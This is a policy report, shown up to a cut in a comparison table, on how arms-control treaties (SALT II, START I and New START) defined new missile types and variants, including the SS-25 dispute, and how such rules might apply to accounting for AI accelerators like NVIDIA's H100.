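# Defining new types and variants of AI accelerators for treaty accounting

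## What a type is, and how AI accelerators are made and sold

An AI accelerator is a processor for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in training and running AI models. Some researchers who want international limits on AI propose limiting these chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Before inspectors can count them, the parties to a treaty have to agree which objects belong together. Treaties do this with *types*, which are named classes of items with declared data that apply to every unit in the class.

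Accounting for an item gets harder when the item changes. Suppose a state has declared 50,000 accelerators of one model, along with the model's silicon area, amount of memory and peak speed. A year later the supplier changes the chip, perhaps to repair a fault that no customer would notice, or perhaps to double the memory. Either way, the new units arrive in the same data centre, quite possibly under the same name, and someone has to decide whether the old declaration still covers them.

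The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with missiles and wrote rules for it into START I, the strategic arms treaty of 1991. The United States and Russia kept a system of types in its successor, New START. Both treaties have since expired, New START on 5 February 2026 after fifteen years in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

No such treaty has ever covered AI chips, and as of early December 2026 no agreement that limits them is in force. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had also agreed to a channel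 for AI incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this. None of these understandings, as reported, concerns the number or kind of chips a state may hold.

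The existing limits are export restrictions, which Washington sets by itself. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent named the H200, from the American company NVIDIA, as the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes newer proposals in the US Congress. One bill would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors are, and another would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of computing power abroad. Researchers have proposed methods for verifying a joint slowdown, and *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) collects a number of them for a general audience. Any treaty rule for chip types is therefore currently either a proposal or an analogy with the rules for missiles.

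### A missile in outline

A ballistic missile is a stack of stages with a payload on top. Each stage has its own engine and its own solid or liquid propellant, and falls away once the propellant has burned. Under START I, a section counts as a stage only if it can add more than 1,000 metres per second to the payload's speed. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, this excludes the smaller propulsive devices near the nose.

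The front section, at the top of the missile, holds one or more reentry vehicles, which are built to survive the descent through the atmosphere and can each hold one warhead. Some missiles carry one warhead, while others carry several and aim each separately (MIRV, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). A MIRV missile usually has a dispensing mechanism, a small powered platform that separates from the last stage and manoeuvres before releasing each reentry vehicle. But a missile can have this mechanism and still carry only one reentry vehicle, as the Soviet SS-25 did.

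Throw-weight is the weight of everything a missile delivers: the reentry vehicles, the device that releases or aims them, and any decoys. Negotiators cared about it because a missile with spare throw-weight could carry more warheads than its owner had put on it.

### What a treaty does with a type

The most important use of a type is to supply numbers that would otherwise have to be measured unit by unit. The parties to START I attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile instead of counting the warheads actually mounted on each missile. Under Article III in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a type that existed at signature got the number written in an agreed data base, and a new type got the largest number of reentry vehicles with which its owner had flight-tested it. The parties then multiplied that number by the number of missiles of the type, so any mistake was multiplied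 too. If 100 missiles are counted under a one-warhead type when they belong in a three-warhead type, the total is 200 warheads too low. (New START's parties counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, so this error mattered less for them.) A chip treaty that capped computing capacity could work like START I, with the parties multiplying the number of units of each type by the type's declared speed.

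How the parties describe their hardware affects the data they declare. Late in the START I talks, the Soviet Union insisted on calculating the throw-weight of its SS-N-23 submarine-launched missile by the method for missiles with a separate dispensing mechanism. The United States had understood that the missile's last stage did the dispensing itself, which called for a different method. It restated its view but accepted the Soviet figure, and reserved the right to contest the method for any new or modified missile of similar design.

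One unit of a type can also determine how all the others are counted. Many START I definitions have this effect because they contain the phrase "of a type, any one of which". Soviet SS-24s in fixed silos counted as missiles for mobile launchers because other SS-24s were deployed on trains, so every spare SS-24 counted toward the limit of 250 spare mobile missiles. No one has agreed to apply the phrase to chips, but as an illustration, if one unit of a declared model ran at a higher speed after a change of settings, that speed would apply to every unit of the model.

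Type definitions can also determine what a state may have at all. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary, START I banned new types of heavy missile but allowed a limited number of existing ones, so the legality of a changed heavy missile depended on whether it counted as "new". The negotiators based the threshold for "heavy" on the declared launch weight and throw-weight of the Soviet SS-19, 106,000 kg and 4,350 kg, and classed any type that exceeded either figure as heavy.

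Finally, inspectors need to know what they should see. The START I parties agreed that launch canisters of different types must be distinguishable. An inspector can therefore compare a canister with the declaration and object if they don't match.

### Same item, variant or new type

When a declared item changes, it can be treated in one of three ways. The least burdensome for the declaring state is to treat it as the *same item*, on the grounds that nothing relevant has changed. The state then doesn't have to declare a new class or hold a demonstration, but it remains bound by the old data. Under START I, for example, a state could not flight-test a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to its type, however much the missile had improved.

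A *variant* is a declared subclass within a type. Its members can be distinguished from the rest of the type but are not different enough to fall outside it. Declaring a variant requires showing the other side the difference. START I required exhibitions, at which the owner displayed the item. The owner could choose the distinguishing features, but they had to include a functional difference, and if that difference was not visible from outside, the owner had to add an external one. A party that found the features unconvincing could take the matter to the treaty's consultative commission, the standing body for compliance questions.

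Exhibitions are a nuisance, and this affected what states declared. The United States listed the B-52G and the B-52H as separate variants among its bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles. It declared no variants for its B-52 test aircraft, even though some of them might be Gs or Hs. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that there was no need to, and that declaring variants would have meant exhibitions. However, states had to declare a missile as a variant if its dimensions had changed by more than a small margin but by less than the new-type threshold.

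A *new type* must differ by enough from every previously declared type on at least one listed parameter, but the parameter can be different for each comparison. A missile could differ from type A in its number of stages, from type B in its propellant and from type C in the diameter of its first stage. According to the American commentary, the thresholds are meant to require serious engineering work and flight tests before a state can claim a new type. A missile moved from a submarine to a silo remained the same type, and the limits for both kinds of basing applied to it.

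A state that declares a new type gets a new set of data for it, including a separate warhead number. It also gains time, because a new type still being tested, called a *prototype*, did not count towards the main limits. A state that wants more warheads on a missile than the old type allows therefore has a reason to call it new. But where new types are forbidden or bring burdensome obligations, the same state will prefer to call the missile an improved version of the old one.

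### From mask to server

NVIDIA's H100 is a useful example of how chips are made because NVIDIA has published a lot about it. NVIDIA (2022) announced it as the successor to the A100. The H100 begins as a *design*, a complete drawing of the circuit, called GH100. A manufacturer uses the design to make a set of *masks*, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Light transfers the patterns, one layer at a time, to a *wafer*, a thin disc of silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the H100, does this with a process called 4N.

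Saws then cut the wafer into *dies*. The GH100 die is very large for a single piece of silicon, measuring 814 mm² and holding 80 billion transistors. A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², so it can yield at most 86 such dies, and in practice fewer because some at the round edge are incomplete.

After production starts, engineers often find faults, or ways to get more working dies from a wafer. They then change some or all of the masks, and the dies made from the changed set are a new *stepping*. A stepping may alter nothing that a user could measure, or it may raise the speed the chip can sustain. The maker can sell it under the old name in either case. Steppings are awkward for a treaty because the chip has physically changed, perhaps trivially, and the evidence of the change is in the factory.

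The next step is *binning*, which means sorting dies by how many of their parts work reliably. The full GH100 design contains 144 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic, but no H100 in NVIDIA's published specifications uses all of them. The version for NVIDIA's own SXM5 board has 132 enabled, and the version on a standard PCIe expansion card has 114. The design also has room for six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and both versions use five. NVIDIA's documents give these counts with little explanation, but Spheron, a vendor, writes that dies that cannot run 132 blocks reliably can still ship as 114-block cards. Spheron is a weak source on another company's manufacturing, but the practice is common in the industry and the counts are consistent with it.

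Binning also makes the comparison with missiles less apt. The START I thresholds were meant to be hard to cross, and lengthening a missile's first stage does take years of work, but a chipmaker can turn a 132-block product into a 114-block product by switching blocks off.

The working die then goes into a *package* with its memory, which on the H100 SXM5 is 80 GB in five stacks beside the die. The package sits on a *board*, which supplies power and connections to other accelerators, and the boards go into a *server*. NVIDIA sells baseboards with four or eight H100s, and its DGX H100 server contains eight. Thirty-two of these servers, with 256 accelerators in total, make up what NVIDIA calls a SuperPOD. NVIDIA has also put the H100 on a card with a network adapter (the H100 CNX) and in a module with a general-purpose processor (the Grace Hopper Superchip).

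The *product name* comes last and is a poor guide to everything above. The figures below are from NVIDIA, except the block count for the NVL, a later card, which is from Spheron.

| | H100 SXM5 | H100 PCIe | H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks enabled, of 144 | 132 | 114 | 132 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 94 GB |
| Peak 16-bit matrix rate, teraFLOPS | 989.5 | 800 (preliminary) | 835.5 |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 350 W | 350–400 W |
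| Link between accelerators | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 600 GB/s |

A teraFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. Even this row needs care, because NVIDIA's current specifications list 1,979 teraFLOPS for the SXM version, not 989.5. The larger number assumes *sparsity*, a mode in which the chip skips entries that are zero in a fixed pattern. Without it, the rates are half as high, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet. Two states could therefore declare the same chip in good faith and differ by a factor of two. The NVL's memory figures have a similar problem. One NVIDIA page lists both 188 GB, for a linked pair of cards, and 94 GB, for one card.

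A chip's declared specifications also depend on the date of the declaration. When NVIDIA announced the SXM5 version in 2022, it listed 30 teraFLOPS in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and 3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The current figures are 34 and 3.35, increases of 13 and 12 per cent, while the 16-bit matrix rate has fallen by about 1 per cent. NVIDIA had marked its early performance figures as preliminary, but a state that had copied them into a treaty data base would now hold chips that don't match its declaration.

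A declaration of "H100, 814 mm², 80 GB" would fit both the SXM5 and the PCIe version. The SXM5 draws twice as much power, and NVIDIA put the PCIe card at 65 per cent of the SXM5's performance on a set of ten applications. The H200, which Bessent singled out, would not match the declaration, because its name is different and its memory is larger. Yet Wccftech lists it with the same die area as the H100 and the same 132 blocks as the SXM5.

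## The five per cent rule and the SS-25

SALT II, the strategic arms treaty that preceded START I, used a single threshold of five per cent to decide when a changed missile counted as a new one. President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The United States never ratified it, but both governments said they would keep to its terms. For much of the 1980s they disagreed about whether a small Soviet missile, the SS-25, was within the threshold or far beyond it.

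The Carter administration first proposed a stricter rule, a ban on every new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM, a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 km), according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). The Soviets refused, and the two sides settled on one new type each, which let the United States go ahead with its planned MX missile. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American negotiating team, later described the restriction as only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had hoped for.

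### What made a missile new

Article IV(9) of SALT II (formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979) barred each side from flight-testing or deploying any type of ICBM that had not flown by 1 May 1979, except for one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as light if neither its launch-weight nor its throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM in service at signature.

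The agreed statements attached to the article defined "new". A missile was new if it had a different number of stages from the older ICBMs, or if any stage had changed from liquid to solid propellant or the reverse. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than five per cent. If a hypothetical older missile was 20 metres long and had a throw-weight of 1,000 kg, an improved version could be 19 to 21 metres long with a throw-weight of 950 to 1,050 kg without counting as new. A version with a throw-weight of 1,060 kg would be a new type even if it matched the old missile in everything else.

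The limit applied to decreases as well as increases, but states sometimes fly or deploy a missile with less than its full load. A missile flown with ten reentry vehicles and then deployed with six would lose far more than five per cent of its throw-weight without any redesign. The negotiators therefore made an exception for missiles carrying fewer reentry vehicles or decoys than the maximum with which their type had flown, however much weight that removed. A missile could also carry less propellant, but only if its load was reduced too and the two reductions accounted for the whole decrease in weight. So a state couldn't build a smaller missile and pass it off as a large one with a light load. The exception did not cover heavier loads.

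Much of what makes a missile more useful was missing from the list. A state could improve its guidance, or move it from a silo to a truck, without making it a new type. (A short-term protocol banned the deployment of mobile ICBM launchers, but once it lapsed they were to count towards the general limits like any others.)

Article IV and its agreed statements also gave no length, diameter or weight for any existing missile. The parties kept an agreed data base, but Article XVII, as printed in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limited it to the numbers of arms in each category. A missile's owner therefore knew the baseline for the five per cent rule, but the other side had to estimate it. START I's negotiators later recorded such values.

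### Freezing the one permitted type

The permitted new type had no predecessor to serve as a baseline, so the negotiators based one on its flight tests. From the first launch, every missile of the type had to have the same number of stages and the same propellant in each stage. The four measured parameters could change until the 25th launch or the last launch before deployment began, whichever came first. After that, each had to stay within five per cent of its value at that point. The maximum number of reentry vehicles was also fixed then, at the largest number the missile had flown with, and could not exceed ten.

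This alone would have let a state fly several rather different missiles during the test period and afterwards claim whichever values suited it. The parties largely prevented this by requiring that no two values of any parameter differ by more than ten per cent over the last twelve launches before the freeze. If the smallest throw-weight in those launches was 1,000 kg, the largest could be about 1,100 kg.

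The agreed statements do not explain how to get one "established" value from twelve that vary. It might be the last value or the average, and with a ten per cent spread the choice could use up nearly all of the five per cent allowance. The owner had to report the dates of the first launch and of the launch that ended the test period, but not the values, which the other side had to work out by watching.

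### Two missiles in four months

The Soviet Union first tested the SS-24 ICBM in October 1982 and the SS-25 ICBM in February 1983, according to *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, a State Department memorandum (Timbie, 1985). (American officials put an X in the name of a missile still under test.) The SS-24 was a medium-sized missile with ten reentry vehicles, and Moscow declared it as its one new type. The SS-25 was small, had a single reentry vehicle and travelled on a road vehicle.

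Having used its allowance, the Soviet Union could fit the SS-25 within SALT II only by presenting it as an improved version of an older missile. It chose the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. Timbie listed the SS-13 and two other earlier Soviet solid-fuel missiles of similar size, the SS-16 and SS-20. But SALT II banned the SS-16, including production of its third stage and reentry vehicle, and the SS-20 was not an ICBM.

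The American findings hardened over two years. In January 1984 the White House (1984) told Congress that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous" and that the SS-25 was a "probable" violation. In February 1985 a presidential directive, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), dropped the word "probable" and cited "convincing evidence" from two years of tests, though it ordered more study of whether the SS-25 was consistent with the ban on the SS-16. A second directive with the same title, issued that December (White House, 1985), added that deploying the missile was a further violation.

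All three findings concerned a political commitment. The White House itself said that the legal duty not to defeat the purpose of the unratified treaty had ended in 1981, when Washington made clear that it would not ratify. The SS-25 first flew in 1983, after that duty had ended.

Moscow admitted deploying the missile but denied that this broke SALT II. In October 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, announced that the Soviets were deploying it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact* reported that Vladimir Lomeiko, of the Soviet Foreign Ministry, replied that no deployment had breached the treaty. He did not deny that the missile had been deployed, and could hardly have done so, because Soviet officials had already told the Americans that 18 launchers were deployed. According to the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a secret interagency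 paper on the treaty's consultative commission, those officials reported the launchers while maintaining that the missile, which they called the RS-12M, was not a new type.

### How much heavier was it?

American officials gave the press several reasons for rejecting the Soviet claim, some unrelated to the treaty. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* that "It doesn't look anything like the SS-13." The same newspaper's *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges* listed differences in size, range and propellant. Appearance and range were not on the list of parameters, however, and Timbie described both missiles as solid-fuelled. He gave throw-weight as the only basis for the American objection. The December 1985 directive also relied on throw-weight, although the comparison itself is blacked out in the released copy.

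The published figures for the difference in throw-weight are 50 and 100 per cent, both far above the five per cent threshold. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said in 1986 that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's. Gertz (1986), a Washington Times reporter, took the same figure from a classified report that cited more than 20 flight tests, though only a repost of his article on another site was available for this report. An earlier press report, *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, said the administration believed that the SS-13 carried half as much as the SS-25, which would make the increase 100 per cent. That figure may come from confusing "half as much" with "half as much again".

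Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, answered in June 1986 that the Americans had put the SS-13's payload too low and the SS-25's too high. The Washington Post reported that he cited "technicalities", which the United States rejected. The Post did not report any figure in kilograms from him or what he counted as payload.

The definition of throw-weight left room for an argument about payload. A device that aimed a single reentry vehicle counted towards throw-weight only if it could add no more than 1,000 metres per second to the vehicle's speed. For example, a missile with a 600 kg reentry vehicle and a 250 kg aiming device would have a throw-weight of 850 kg if the device could add 900 metres per second, but 600 kg if it could add 1,100. A dispute over one component could therefore involve a difference many times larger than the five per cent allowance. It is uncertain whether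 Akhromeyev had this in mind.

If the SS-25 appeared 50 per cent heavier in throw-weight than the SS-13 but was really within five per cent, the American estimates would have had to be out by a combined factor of 1.43 (1.5 divided by 1.05). If the SS-25 estimate was right, the SS-13's true throw-weight would have been 43 per cent above the American estimate. If the error was shared equally, the Americans would have put the SS-13 about 18 per cent too low and the SS-25 about 18 per cent too high.

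Errors of that size on the SS-13 were at least conceivable. Steven Miller, who taught defence studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw a "grain of plausibility" in the Soviet justification. In *Salt Shakers*, Miller (1985) pointed out that the Soviets had deployed the SS-13 only in small numbers. He cited the Arms Control Association, which had reported that American intelligence on the SS-13 was weaker than on more recent and important missiles. The United States had to estimate both the SS-13 and the SS-25 from flight tests and intercepted radio signals, because the Soviet Union did not release its design data. Miller concluded that the dispute was about facts, since the treaty was clear but the evidence was not.

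His doubts about the SS-13 are fair, but they are less persuasive as a defence of the SS-25. The American estimates would have to be very wrong for the SS-25 to comply, and Moscow could have shown such an error by releasing one number about a missile from the 1960s. The published American findings gave no margin of error, so an outsider could not rule out the Soviet account, but it was the less likely one.

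### The fifty per cent rule

A separate provision dealt with missiles that carried one reentry vehicle but could carry more. Suppose a missile delivers 1,000 kg, its single reentry vehicle weighs 300 kg, and it already has a device for aiming. Its owner could later turn it into a MIRV missile by adding two more light reentry vehicles, without changing its dimensions or throw-weight.

SALT II therefore required a single reentry vehicle on an existing type of ICBM with an aiming device to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. The device has to fit into the other half, so adding a second reentry vehicle of equal weight would push the missile over its old throw-weight. The White House said the rule was meant to prevent quick conversion of single-warhead missiles. A companion rule limited rehearsals by counting any manoeuvre for releasing a reentry vehicle in a test towards the type's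 maximum, even if the missile released nothing.

The fifty per cent rule applied only to existing types, so Moscow's claim that the SS-25 was an existing type brought the missile under the rule. The United States argued that the SS-25 was either one more new type than the treaty allowed or an existing type whose reentry vehicle was too light.

The logic holds, but the evidence for the second half was thin. The 1984 finding relied on "the one test for which data are available", and the two 1985 directives reaffirmed it without mentioning any others. One test was enough for a breach, since the rule covered testing as well as deployment, but it left the Americans with a single measurement. That measurement depended on the SS-25's throw-weight. If the Americans had overestimated the throw-weight, as Akhromeyev claimed, both charges were weaker. An error about the SS-13 could weaken only the first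 charge.

### Coded signals and the consultative commission

A missile under test transmits data about its performance, called *telemetry*, over 40 to 60 radio channels, and each side listened to the other's transmissions. The Soviets had encrypted some channels since the mid-1970s. American negotiators wanted to limit this encryption, but for several years their superiors forbade them to mention telemetry, to protect intelligence secrets. According to the Washington Post, they could discuss it only after a Soviet negotiator had used the word.

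The compromise allowed encryption unless it impeded verification. Miller called this "maddeningly vague" and thought it was bound to cause trouble. He wrote that both governments had wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that a more specific rule would have revealed what American listening posts could pick up.

Around 1981 the Soviets sharply increased their encryption, which American officials said was most extensive on the SS-25. Earle's "subjective view" was that the increase came when Washington made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. The Americans asked the Soviets to stop all encryption, or at least to return to their practices of June 1979. The Soviets asked which channels the Americans needed to verify the treaty. The Americans had a good reason not to answer, since doing so would have shown the Soviets where to hide things, but this meant they were demanding access to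 data that they refused to identify.

The American complaints were also in some tension with each other. Gertz (1985), in *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, described a secret 1984 report according to which the coding had kept the United States from identifying the characteristics of new and modernised missiles. A few months after that report, the White House had "convincing evidence" about one of these missiles, the SS-25. Both claims can be true, because a state may encrypt some channels or tests and leave others readable. But the more confident the Americans were about the SS-25's throw-weight, the less they could say that encryption had stopped them from checking it.

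The consultative commission was the place to resolve this, and Miller cited an earlier case as an example. In the mid-1970s the United States suspected the Soviets of building forbidden missile silos, and the Soviets supplied information showing that the facilities did not contain missiles. Miller believed that Moscow now refused to discuss SALT II matters because Washington had not ratified the treaty. The secret American paper shows that Soviet officials did answer on the SS-25, though in the answers it records they repeated their claim without supporting data.

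By September 1985 the Americans had stopped trying to resolve the matter there. All the agencies involved agreed that the American delegation should restate the finding and call the violation irreversible, because the Soviets could not unlearn what they had learned from the tests. The delegation would then "not pursue the matter further".

### The rule, the baseline and bad faith

Most of the argument over the SS-25's type arose because the parties had not recorded a baseline. If they had written down the SS-13's throw-weight in 1979 and listed the components it included, Akhromeyev could not have claimed seven years later that the American figure was wrong. The parties would still have had to measure the SS-25, but only its throw-weight would have been in dispute.

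The five per cent threshold itself caused little trouble, since nobody disputed the percentage and the alleged difference was ten times as large. But the rule allowed only one new type, which gave a state with two new missiles a strong reason to describe one of them as old. It also made a missile's legality depend on throw-weight, which the other side had to calculate from flight data, much of it encrypted. The main problem with the encryption ban was its wording, because the parties had agreed to ban encryption that "impedes verification" without agreeing on what that meant.

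The evidence that Moscow acted in bad faith is substantial but circumstantial. It began testing two missiles within four months of each other, encrypted the test data from the disputed one most heavily, and withheld the figures that could have supported its case. But it also disclosed the deployment and the number of launchers. None of this proves that Soviet leaders knew the SS-25 was over the limit, though its designers must have known its throw-weight.

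The Americans had their own reasons to press the charge, and some officials were uneasy about how the administration used it. One told reporters that the December 1985 compliance report was a "political document" that lacked balance, according to The Press' *Arms experts fault report* (1985). The official was criticising the whole report and did not single out the SS-25.

### An end without a ruling

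On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe SALT II, which would have expired at the end of 1985 even if both sides had ratified it. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* gave the pattern of Soviet violations as the main reason. According to Weinberger, the Soviets had deployed 72 SS-25s by 1 June. The commission held a special session in July at Soviet request, but it produced no result. On 28 November the United States exceeded one of the treaty's numerical limits by deploying its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles.

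Nobody ever ruled on whether the SS-25 was a new type, and the Soviet Union kept it. The same directive forecast that within three years the Soviets would flight-test a new version of the missile, possibly with an option for several warheads. The fifty per cent rule had been meant to prevent conversion to several warheads, but the United States had just abandoned that rule along with the rest of SALT II.

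## START I, New START and the RS-24

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Their negotiators kept most of the parameters that SALT II had used to identify a new missile, but replaced the uniform five per cent threshold with a separate one for each parameter. They also recorded the dimensions, launch weights and throw-weights of existing missiles in an agreed database, which left much less room for disputes like the one over the SS-13. States could still argue about which entry was the right baseline, and that question arose in 2007 when Russia tested the RS-24, a multiple-warhead missile that closely resembled an existing single-warhead missile.

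### Six ways to be new

Under START I, a missile was a new type if it differed from every previously declared type in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, solid or liquid, in any stage
- launch weight, by 10 per cent or more
- the length of the assembled missile without its front section, or the length of its first stage, by 10 per cent or more
- the diameter of the first stage, by 5 per cent or more
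- throw-weight, by an increase of 21 per cent or more, together with a change of 5 per cent or more in the length of the first stage

For the other measured parameters a decrease counted as much as an increase, but a missile could not become new by losing throw-weight.

START I's thresholds for weight and length are twice as high as SALT II's, probably because the "new type" label had acquired a different use. SALT II allowed only one new type, so a low threshold was strict because it counted more missiles as new. Under START I, a low threshold would have been lenient, because a state could have obtained a new warhead number by making a small change to a missile. The higher thresholds were meant to require real engineering and flight tests. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* gives a second reason for them, which is that verification and counting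 depended on types being distinct.

The parties also agreed how to measure some of the parameters. For this test, the length of a solid-fuel first stage was the length of its motor, meaning the case filled with propellant. For a liquid-fuel first stage, it was the combined length of the tanks. Fitting a longer nozzle therefore did not increase the measured length. If a state claimed a new type on the basis of launch weight, the other side could weigh the old and new missiles or determine their weights by some other agreed means.

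### The precautions around throw-weight

Throw-weight had been central to the SS-25 dispute, so the negotiators tightened the rule on it. An increase in throw-weight could no longer make a missile a new type unless the first stage also changed. The owner also had to measure both changes against the same earlier type. Otherwise, a state could have compared its missile's throw-weight with one old type and its first stage with another, and claimed that a missile close to both was a new type.

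A missile can carry a heavier load over a shorter distance, so the negotiators had to fix the range as well. A new type of ICBM had to demonstrate its throw-weight over at least 11,000 km, or over 10,000 km if it could not fly that far. They ruled out the shorter distance for any missile declared to be new by comparison with the SS-25. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* explains that the SS-25 had already carried its greatest throw-weight more than 10,000 km, so a successor tested at only 10,000 km could have shown a large increase without much redesign. The negotiators therefore already expected in 1991 that somebody might try to make a new type out of the SS-25.

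In the treaty's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* (an SLBM is a submarine-launched ballistic missile), each side promised not to raise the throw-weight of an existing type by more than 21 per cent of its initial value. A missile that started at 1,000 kg could therefore go up to 1,210 kg and remain the same type. At 1,210 kg or more, it was a new type if its first stage had also changed by at least 5 per cent. If the first stage had changed by less, and the missile matched the old type in everything else, any throw-weight above 1,210 kg was forbidden.

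The parties declared throw-weight in multiples of 50 kg, so the owner of the 1,000 kg missile could have declared up to 1,200 kg and stayed within the old type, but would have had to declare at least 1,250 kg to claim a new one.

A state might also have wanted to understate the throw-weight of a new type, since START I limited each side's total. The protocol made this harder by requiring the owner to calculate the greatest load the missile could deliver to 11,000 km, and then demonstrate at least that much in flight. The owner could choose its own method of calculation but had to use agreed assumptions, such as full propellant tanks and an Earth that does not rotate. If the other side disputed the figure, the owner's figure stood until the consultative commission resolved the matter. The parties needed some number to count with in the meantime, but this rule gave the owner little reason to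 settle the dispute quickly.

### Variants and prototypes

START I set high thresholds for a new type, so a missile could change a good deal and still count as the same type. An agreed statement therefore required the owner to declare a variant if any dimension of a missile differed from that of another missile of the same type by more than three per cent but less than the new-type threshold. For differences below three per cent, declaring a variant was optional.

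Suppose the declared length of a missile, without its front section, is 20 m. A 20.5 m version is 2.5 per cent longer, and its owner can leave it undeclared. A 21 m version is 5 per cent longer, and the owner has to declare it as a variant. A 22 m version is 10 per cent longer and counts as a new type. The rule was about dimensions, so a heavier missile of unchanged size did not trigger it.

Under START I, a prototype was a new type of missile at an early stage. A new type remained a prototype as long as its owner had attributed no warheads or throw-weight to it, flown no more than 20 of the missiles and deployed no launchers. This status was meant to let a state alter or cancel a missile before it counted towards the main limits. When the treaty was signed, the United States had one prototype, the Small ICBM.

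The rules for prototypes gave designers some leeway. When the parties determined the throw-weight of a new type, they ignored its first seven flights unless one of them had carried more than any later flight by over 20 per cent or 250 kg, whichever was less. Some of the throw-weight data were not due until the eighth flight. Prototype status could delay the counting of a new missile, but it could not make an existing missile count as a new type, because every prototype was by definition a missile of a new type.

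For most new types, START I also set a minimum number of warheads to be counted, so that a state could not test a large missile with one or two reentry vehicles and add more later. The parties took 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle flown on the type, and rounded down. For example, a throw-weight of 1,250 kg and a reentry vehicle of 110 kg give 4.5, so the missile would count as carrying at least four warheads even if it had flown with only two. SALT II had addressed the same risk by requiring a single reentry vehicle to be heavy, whereas START I allowed a light one but counted extra warheads for the unused throw-weight.

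### New START's three per cent

New START, which came into force in February 2011, had a much shorter test than START I and dropped launch weight and throw-weight as criteria. A missile was a new type if it differed from every earlier type in its number of stages or its propellant. It was also new if the length of the missile without its front section, the length of its first stage or the diameter of its first stage differed by more than three per cent.

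The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains the three per cent threshold for new types. Inspectors accepted a missile as the declared one if its measurements were within three per cent of the values in the data base, and the negotiators chose the same percentage for new types. If the declared length is 20 m, a measurement of 20.6 m confirms the declaration, but a missile 20.7 m long is a new type.

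New START made the tolerance equal to the new-type threshold, which removed a difficulty that START I had handled with compulsory variants. Under START I, a missile 5 per cent longer than the declared one was visibly different but belonged to the same type, so it had to be listed separately as a variant. Under New START it was a new type, and variants became optional. A tolerance larger than the threshold would have been worse than the START I mismatch, because inspectors would have confirmed some new types as old ones, as with a tolerance of 3 per cent and a threshold of 1 per cent.

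The missing parameters are the ones that an inspector cannot check by measuring the missile. Checking throw-weight in particular requires flight data, and New START provided much less of it than START I. According to the Arms Control Association, the parties no longer needed START I's extensive exchange of telemetry because New START did not limit new types of missile. Under New START, each party shared data on up to five flights a year.

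A threshold of three per cent is easy to cross, and in START I it would have defeated the purpose of the definition. New START's parties could accept it because a state gained little by crossing it. They counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, so classifying a missile as new did not bring a new allowance of warheads. New START still allowed prototypes, with the same ceiling of 20 missiles flown, but each one had to carry a unique identifier, and the owner had to notify the other side about them.

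A smaller change, to the definition of a stage, could also affect the result. New START dropped START I's threshold of 1,000 metres per second and counted any section with a propulsion unit, except a mechanism for dispensing reentry vehicles. Adding a small motor that contributed 500 metres per second would not change the number of stages under START I, but would raise it by one under New START and make the missile a new type.

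### Topol and Topol-M under three treaties

The SS-25, known in Russian as Topol, was succeeded by Topol-M, which came in silo and road-mobile versions with one warhead each. Under START I, Russia treated Topol-M as a variant of Topol. The U.S. Department of Defense's list of START I agreements includes one on the exhibition of the "RS-12M ICBM, Variant 2, for Silo Launcher". Soviet officials had used the designation RS-12M for the SS-25.

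The table compares the two missiles and applies each treaty's thresholds to them. The verdicts are this report's own calculations, and neither government ever applied all three tests to the pair. The dimensions and launch weights are those Russia declared under START I. The throw-weights come from secondary sources. The Federation of American Scientists gives 1,000 kg for Topol, and *Bulava has six warheads* (2006), an article about Russia's treaty data, gives 1,200 kg for Topol-M. Both missiles have three solid-fuel stages.

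| | Topol | Topol-M | Change | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3.2% | within 5% | within 10% | over 3% |
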